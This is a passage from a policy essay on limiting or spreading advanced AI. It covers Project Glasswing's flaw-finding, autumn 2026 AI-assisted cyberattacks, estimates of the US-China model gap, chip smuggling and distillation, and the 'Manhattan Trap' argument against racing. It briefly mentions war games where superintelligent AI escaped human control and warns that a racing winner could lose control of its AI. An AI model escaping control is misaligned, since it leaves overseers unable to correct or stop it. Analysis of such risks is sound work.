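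Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He finds some hope in about 100 war games his group has run. The American and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped human control.

Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. One rule might require frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that research and training now take about half. He thinks the rule would slow AI progress by perhaps 25% to 50%. China might catch up a little, but he expects its progress to slow too, because Chinese developers copy many American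 ideas and learn from American models. If he is right, the United States could delay the most dangerous capabilities without waiting for a treaty or a longer lead.

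## The case for wide access and stronger defences

An American lead, a treaty or a limit on research compute could each delay dangerous capabilities, but none of them would make a hospital's computers safer once the delay ended. Supporters of wide access expect restrictions on AI to fail within a few years, and they want governments to use that time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

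### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with supporters of non-proliferation that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen. She also agrees that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but she disagrees that strict, indefinite limits on access are the only way to manage the danger.

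Toner's main point is that controls on the frontier work very differently from controls on a fixed level of ability. The best model at any time needs a huge data centre, so governments can keep track of who is building it. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Like Choussat, Toner expects enforcement to become more invasive and less effective as the hardware requirement falls, but she concludes that governments should not rely on it for long.

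Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". This is close to Heim and Pilz's "critical period", but Toner's buffer can begin earlier, as soon as people can clearly forecast the capability. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer without restricting AI. Keeping new models private for months or years, which Toner supports, also lengthens it.

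She is therefore closer to some advocates of control than her title suggests. She has found that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. She mainly disagrees with people who want to keep a capability out of terrorists' hands forever.

Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

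### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more suspicious of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They use the word to mean a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whereas *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defined it as the capacity to adapt.

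Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including bans on selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan require stronger justification for a restriction if it responds to harms nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or relies on emergency powers instead of legislation.

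Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. They also expect restrictions to grow. Open-weight models undermine limits on chips, so a government that imposes those limits will go on to restrict the models, then paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of control to say where they would stop. They do accept some mild measures, such as export controls and voluntary testing before release.

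Their historical example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs into software until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale that no person can match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because companies have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Even so, in the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites.

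Fuzzers are an imperfect comparison because they find crashes, which an expert usually has to turn into attacks. The newest AI models can do both.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology, and they acknowledge that an attacker can skip this process. A hospital has to go through it, so the slow adoption that makes them calm about jobs is also a reason to worry about defence. They want public investment to speed up adoption, but admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience requires legislation, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a company with one order.

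### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a broader political objection to central control. His philosophy, described in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), is "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, as long as they don't require a trusted authority to run them. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because people who are easy to attack will eventually accept a ruler who offers protection.

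Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that defence is hopeless mainly when one country or company is far ahead (Buterin, 2025). He is answering advocates of dominance, who say that one country must get far ahead because defence is hopeless. If the world's second-best AI is nearly as good as the best, it can help everyone else build sensors, find flaws in their software and resist manipulation. This is a good reason to fear a monopoly, but spreading AI among defenders also spreads it among criminals. Buterin does not think that making frontier AI more capable is good just because the developer publishes it.

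Buterin would also like governments to be able to slow everyone down if AI became dangerous, by cutting the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large industrial AI chips would need three signatures each week from international bodies to keep running. The signatures would authorise every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Buterin considers this fairer and safer than Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a decisive lead and force terms on China. But he regards it as a stopgap, because he expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do five years earlier.

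The three proposals put money into many of the same things, but differ over what to restrict.

| | What to fund | What to restrict | What to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Security training for infrastructure operators, AI security tools, broad vaccines and antivirals, protective equipment, disease monitoring | New frontier models, for months or a few years | Open models after a delay |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for reporting flaws, screening of synthetic biology orders | As little as possible | Open models without a licensing regime |
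| Buterin | Clean indoor air, rapid tests, open-source vaccines, secure software and hardware | Industrial AI chips everywhere, in an emergency | Open defensive tools, and AI that people can run themselves |

Buterin would use legal liability as well as public money. He would make the owners of equipment pay if an AI took it over and caused a catastrophe. A water company would then have a financial reason to secure its pumps, whoever had built the AI.

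### Whether defenders can afford every threat

Choussat also objects to adaptation buffers with his example of two simultaneous pandemics, which would be cheaper to release than to prepare for. He makes the same point about missile defence, where an enemy can defeat expensive interceptors by firing more missiles or hiding a bomb in a shipping container. He believes the cost of defence grows exponentially as threats multiply, while the cost of attack grows only linearly.

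That would be true if every threat, and every combination of threats, needed its own defence. Some defences work against many threats at once. Buterin suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and each case infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. Air filters that cut transmission 18-fold would reduce that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would shrink or at least stop growing. The same filters would work against a second disease released on the same day, at no extra cost.

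The calculation depends on almost everyone having these protections. If half of all infections happened in places without clean air, better air elsewhere would cut the total by a factor of only 1.6. All three measures together would cut it by a factor of about 7, so each measles case would still infect around two people. Two pandemics would also strain the same hospital beds and laboratories, even if the filters worked equally well against both. The two-pandemic example is therefore a better argument against relying on vaccines and hospitals than against measures that block any airborne disease.

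Buterin admits that his biological defences do not cover killer drones the size of mosquitoes or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He thinks both would work too slowly to wipe out humanity suddenly, and that people could develop defences against them. Choussat gives almost the same examples of threats that ordinary preparations could not stop. The two disagree about whether people could develop new defences in time.

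### Project Glasswing

Anthropic created an adaptation buffer for software in April 2026 by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries joined later.

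Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for more than a decade. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

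Firefox is the best evidence that defenders can use a short delay well. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older model found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed in a single release. Of these, 180 were serious flaws that could be triggered by normal use, such as visiting a web page. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

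Some of Firefox's older defences also worked. Researchers had previously broken out of the sealed-off process that displays web pages by tampering with certain objects in a more powerful part of the browser. Mozilla then froze those objects, and it later found in its logs that the AI had tried the same route many times and failed. That one design change blocked a whole family of attacks, including some that nobody had thought of yet.

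Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that software defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Defenders will find them all only if programmers add flaws more slowly than AI finds them. Mozilla plans to scan new code as its developers write it.

#### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

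Most open-source projects do not have 100 people available to fix security bugs. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without an outside check, and the maintainers had fixed 629. That is about 12%, up from 6% in May, and users may not have installed all the fixes.

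Several maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies with paid staff worked much faster on their own code, using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable, publicly sold Anthropic model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that the shortage of people to check and repair code matters more than access to the best model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift its support towards fixing flaws and distributing the repairs.

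Some security experts distrust the figures. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, compared Anthropic's published records. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in the detailed ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

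Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them. But outsiders therefore cannot check its largest numbers, and the company benefits when people think its model is uniquely powerful. Mozilla's figures deserve more trust because its own engineers fixed the bugs, and it published a sample of the reports.

Glasswing is limited evidence for wide access. Defenders had a head start only because Anthropic kept the model private, and Anthropic cited the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead. But the program reached few of the organisations that most need help. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient, and worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. In October, Anthropic expanded a separate program that lets security professionals apply for one of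 three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to paid ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found none of the exploited weaknesses were new. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice would have stopped most of them.

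These attacks support the case for building resilience rather than restricting access. Keeping Mythos Preview private could not prevent criminals from using weaker models against old flaws. Withdrawing their tools did not work well either. The most prominent was Artex, an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences, which criminals began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but anyone who had kept a copy could go on using or sharing it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet by late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

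On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). That week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI named no victims and gave no count, so its warning gives little indication of how much damage the attackers did.

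Organisations leave known weaknesses open because repairs cost money and interrupt work. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. AI will not remove this problem by itself. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI makes a mistake, but a defender's AI could accidentally shut down a hospital network.

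Defenders may also have to work much faster. On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks just to repair. The autumn attacks may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen once open models can find new flaws as well as Mythos Preview does.

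### Biology

Biology has no counts of flaws and fixes to show whether defenders are keeping up. The main evidence on whether AI helps novices comes from developers' own tests, including uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that, according to several of its biology evaluations, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

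OpenAI warned about what a model could contribute, which is only part of what an attack requires. Bostrom's proposals for DNA orders and laboratory staff assume that an attacker needs materials and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan add that attackers need practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. They would screen orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls by trying to get past them. These measures would also help against attackers who had never used AI.

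It is still uncertain whether these obstacles are enough. A model that coached a novice through laboratory mistakes could partly make up for the novice's lack of skill, but the novice would still need materials and equipment. Screening therefore becomes more valuable as models improve, though it would not stop a trained biologist who already had access to a laboratory.

Delays in building defences also do more harm in biology than in software. A company can repair its software and restore its files from a backup after the first attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading. Even a small chance that AI gives a novice enough help to cause an outbreak may therefore justify withholding certain biological capabilities for longer than hacking skills.

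### Where a delay lets defenders catch up

Well-staffed software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, as Mozilla did. Open-source projects could benefit almost as much from a delay if someone paid for more people to check and repair their code. Without that help, AI would mostly add to a list of unfixed flaws during the delay, and some of those flaws would remain when attackers get a comparable model.

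Hospitals, schools and small utilities are harder to help. The attackers of autumn 2026 used weaknesses that such organisations had already had time to fix, so a few more months would probably postpone the harm without preventing much of it. Money for new equipment would help more, as would Buterin's liability rule, although a fine could hurt a poor hospital without making it more secure.

How much a delay helps against biological threats depends on how long each defence takes to build. Governments could probably tighten screening and stockpile protective equipment within a year or so if they made it a priority. Installing equipment to clean the air in most buildings would take much longer than the six to nine months by which Chhabra thought America led China, and researchers might never produce a vaccine that works against every strain of flu. A temporary restriction is therefore most useful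 if governments start with the quick measures and keep paying for the slow ones after the restriction ends.

Delaying a weapon like mirror life only postpones the harm unless researchers find a defence or governments agree on lasting controls. Choussat's case for permanent restriction is strongest for such weapons, but they involve far fewer capabilities than the hacking that attackers are doing now.

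## How much time a lead can buy

Many of the most useful defences take months or years to build, so the length of an American lead matters. In 2026, published estimates put the best Chinese models from a few weeks to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary because the tests differ and people disagree about what counts as catching up.

### The measured gap

CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty. It measured how far a Chinese model was behind by the time since an American model first showed the same ability. In April, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

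Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Other tests cover only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short problems and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In a study that The Decoder describes, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure how long a task each model could manage, based on the time a human would need to do it.

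| Period or date | Models compared | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Chinese and American | Epoch AI, general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Open and closed | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months on average |
| 2026 | Open and closed | Lyptus Research, hacking | 5.7 months |
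| July 2026 | Open and closed | AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Open and closed | Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open and closed | Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In July 2026, a new Chinese model seemed to make these figures out of date. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

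British and American government testers soon found that this was not true of hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models completed on average 28.5 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, and Kimi K3 completed 17. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

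The gap has not closed since then. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that did better than Kimi K3 on its hacking index. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can tune a model for tests they have already seen, so public benchmarks tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro also looked closer on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, where it matched American models about two months old. CAISI, which used some unpublished tests and chose its whole set before seeing the results, found it eight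 months behind.

The estimated gap also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI's estimate is four months if an open model only has to score too close to the closed one to tell which is better, and six if it has to score higher. The same index gives a third estimate of about seven months, since open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

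A test on which most models get nearly everything right can make the gap between them look smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of hard science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical problem were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek's.

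Comparisons also depend on the choice of American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

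For misuse, however, a model well behind the frontier can be good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, but find that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build its attacks on Firefox from published security fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but an attack that works is useful to a criminal either way.

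A low price can also make up for some of a model's lack of skill. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one working. A real attacker would do worse, because failed attempts can alert a network's defenders, and AISI's simulation had none.

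### How long a small group has to wait

A group that wants to train its own dangerous model has to wait until it can afford to. If the cost of reproducing a capability halves every h months, a group with budget B can match a model that first cost C after

h × log₂(C / B) months

Suppose the original model cost $1 billion and the group has $10 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes about 6.6 halvings. The group waits about 53 months if the cost halves every 8 months, and about 27 months if it halves every 4.

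Both values of h are realistic. Barnett's range for better algorithms, a factor of 3 to 60 each year, means the compute needed halves every 7.6 months at the slow end and every two months at the fast end. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait further. The budget and the original cost are only illustrations, but the result is not very sensitive to them, since a group with a tenth of the money needs only 3.3 more halvings.

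If someone publishes the weights of a nearly equal model after six months, the group waits six months whether the original model cost $1 billion or $100 billion, because it no longer has to train its own. Chip controls can then slow the group only by delaying whoever publishes the model.

A group still needs hardware to run the model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A well-funded group might therefore wait about six months for a capability, while a person with a gaming computer might wait about a year.

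### What a lead is worth in ability

A few months can also mean a large difference in ability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend holds and a follower improves at the same pace, the difference in task length is

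2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10 for a 12-month lead

2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 100 for a 24-month lead

METR found that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. By this calculation, a country's models could complete tasks of about seven hours if it were seven months behind, less than three hours if it were 12 months behind, and 16 minutes if it were 24 months behind.

These are mostly software tasks, and other skills may improve more slowly. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 5.7 months, so a 12-month lead would mean AI that can complete tasks about four times as long. An army whose AI could complete tasks ten times as long would not be ten times as strong.

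Faster progress makes a lead more valuable to someone who wants an advantage over China, but it does not give defenders more time. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old computers needs 18 months whether AI abilities double every four months or every twelve. Defenders' AI tools would improve faster too, but that helps only defenders with the staff and money to use them.

### How the lead leaks away

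Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but not the chips, and that they have stayed close by getting around American restrictions. There is good evidence that they do get around the restrictions, but it is much harder to say how many months each method saves them.

#### Smuggled chips

Chips are smuggled into China on a large scale. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips. By Barnett's figures, a frontier training run takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so one smuggling ring may have moved enough for a run, if the chips ended up in the same place. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips.

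#### Rented data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, write that Washington closed this loophole largely because of a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. They expect the new rule to help American laboratories widen their lead. It is too early to check, because Chinese companies may still be releasing models they trained on rented chips before the rule came out.

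#### Distillation

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for use in training, a practice called distillation. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that laboratories do this to avoid building their own supply of training data. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend some support to the accusation. Those results may be weak because American companies block many hacking requests, so a laboratory that copies their models gets few examples of that skill.

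Tarun Chhabra's estimates for Anthropic imply that distillation has shortened the United States' lead by six to nine months, about as long as the lead that remains. Nobody outside the companies can check this figure. A laboratory has to query a model to distill it, so a company that keeps a new model private for six months delays copying as well as misuse, but it also gives up six months of sales.

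#### Stolen weights

A rival that stole the weights of the best American model could erase the American lead overnight. The United States would then be ahead only by what its companies had built since the theft, and they might not know they had lost the rest of their lead.

But a government that stole a powerful model would have good reasons to keep it secret, including its value for spying, so the theft would not necessarily give criminals access to it. Theft therefore threatens an American lead over China more than it threatens efforts to keep dangerous AI away from small groups, unless the thief is a criminal gang or publishes the weights.

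#### American customers for Chinese models

American companies are also helping Chinese models to spread. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), these companies like the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs call using the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years.

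Much of this business runs on American hardware. Bresnick and colleagues count at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model to customers. Some of the money goes back to China, because companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with Moonshot, its developer. That income can pay for research, but an American company that runs a Chinese model gives the developer no new technical knowledge. This leak is therefore probably slower than smuggling or distillation.

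The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to build up its own open models. These measures might win back customers and reduce the security risk, but they would not slow proliferation, since criminals can download American weights as easily as Chinese ones.

### Whether chip controls slow China or make it self-sufficient

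Anthropic calls the export controls "incredibly successful" and points out that Chinese AI executives name the shortage of chips as a main obstacle. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, said supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives who want to buy American chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but they also have a reason not to tell investors that they are falling behind.

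Jeffrey Ding warns in ChinAI that the export controls may speed up China's move to its own advanced chips. Before the controls, a Chinese company could buy from Nvidia instead of using an inferior domestic chip. A ban on the better chip gives domestic manufacturers customers, income and experience that subsidies alone might not provide.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient. China launched its main industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and its national chip fund years before the controls. Despite that spending, it still lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The early start shows that China did not need the controls as a motive, but they could still have affected how hard it tries.

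How Chinese companies use chips offers some evidence for both sides. Bresnick and colleagues write that Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips inside China, as we would expect if Ding is right. But they add that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad.

Huawei could make more chips even if its output falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, as projected. For example, its share would halve if its output grew by 50% while Nvidia's tripled. That share matters most in a race to build the best model, but the absolute number of chips matters more for proliferation, because reproducing an existing capability takes fewer chips each year. China could therefore fall further behind the frontier and still have plenty of chips to reproduce last year's dangerous models.

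The history of the gap does not settle the argument either. Chow reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, when the first controls on advanced chips took effect. If they were right, China caught up quickly under the controls. But Epoch AI has measured no gap longer than 14 months since 2023, so the early estimates may have been too high. And no one can observe how close China would be today if it had been free to buy every chip it wanted.

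Anthropic and Ding could both be right, since controls can slow China for several years and leave it more independent afterwards. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the danger is concentrated in the next few years.

### How large a lead is plausible, and against whom

The United States now leads China's best laboratories by roughly six to nine months. CAISI's estimate of eight months, Epoch AI's long-run average of seven and Chhabra's estimate all fall in that range. The lead is probably shorter for some commercial work, such as building websites, and longer for the most difficult hacking. It could be longer still if American companies have much stronger models they have not released.

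A lead of a year looks achievable, since Epoch AI has already measured one of 14 months. Anthropic's upper goal of 24 months would be much harder to reach. Suppose tighter controls gave the United States the 11-fold advantage in compute that Anthropic cites. If China learned every new method as soon as American companies did, it could match an American model once better algorithms had cut the compute required by a factor of 11. That would take about 26 months at the slowest rate Barnett cites and seven months at the fastest. A two-year lead would therefore require slow progress in algorithms and almost no smuggling, distillation or theft, unless American companies also kept their best methods secret.

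Slowing China would also delay criminals and most other countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese laboratories fell 14 months behind and nobody else published anything better, a group that relied on open models would be about 14 months behind too. But an American company could cut that to six months by publishing its own model, which the House chairs' proposal might encourage.

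Beijing could lengthen the delay without Washington's help by telling Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving toward this on their own. But in July Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights, which suggests that not all of them have done so.

No lead over China would delay a criminal who uses an American model through a stolen or illegally resold account. The criminal can use the newest public model the day it comes out, and has to get past only the company's safeguards.

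## How rivals respond to a bid for dominance, and the nuclear precedent

Estimates of the American lead assume that China will keep competing much as it does now, but an open bid for dominance could change its behaviour. Beijing might steal more American technology, cut corners to catch up, or attack American data centres while it still could. Critics conclude that a bid for dominance would cause the dangers its supporters hope to prevent. Supporters reply that a wide enough lead would end the race. They can also point to nuclear weapons, which the United States built first and only nine countries have today.

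### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises behind the case for an American race to superintelligence and argue that racing is a mistake even if both are true. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. This would require a way to defeat nuclear retaliation and a sudden leap in AI ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The second is that governments understand this advantage and put their own survival first. If China did not understand it, China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.

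A government that believed all this would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. An attack would risk nuclear war, but Beijing might expect a limited strike on data centres and chip factories to stay limited, and might prefer that risk to permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger:

- China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win.
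- The United States could hide its project, but rivals would probably notice the huge data centres and the electricity they used.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the model's weights, the American lead disappears. But better security would not solve the problem, because preventing the theft would take away Beijing's easiest way of keeping up and make an attack look more attractive.

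Racing also makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise makes this loss of control both more likely and worse, though they do not estimate its probability. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped. If its abilities had grown fast enough to leave every rival behind, its developers would have had little time to learn how to control it. They add that even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it.

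This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who holds both premises, but a weaker one to people who only want American companies to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

An attack by a rival is also less certain than theft. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. In each case the attacker was stronger and the target had no nuclear weapons. China would be attacking the United States, which has thousands of them.

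#### Why both sides might prefer to stop

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10 for each | 0 for the United States, 2 for China |
| The United States races | 2 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

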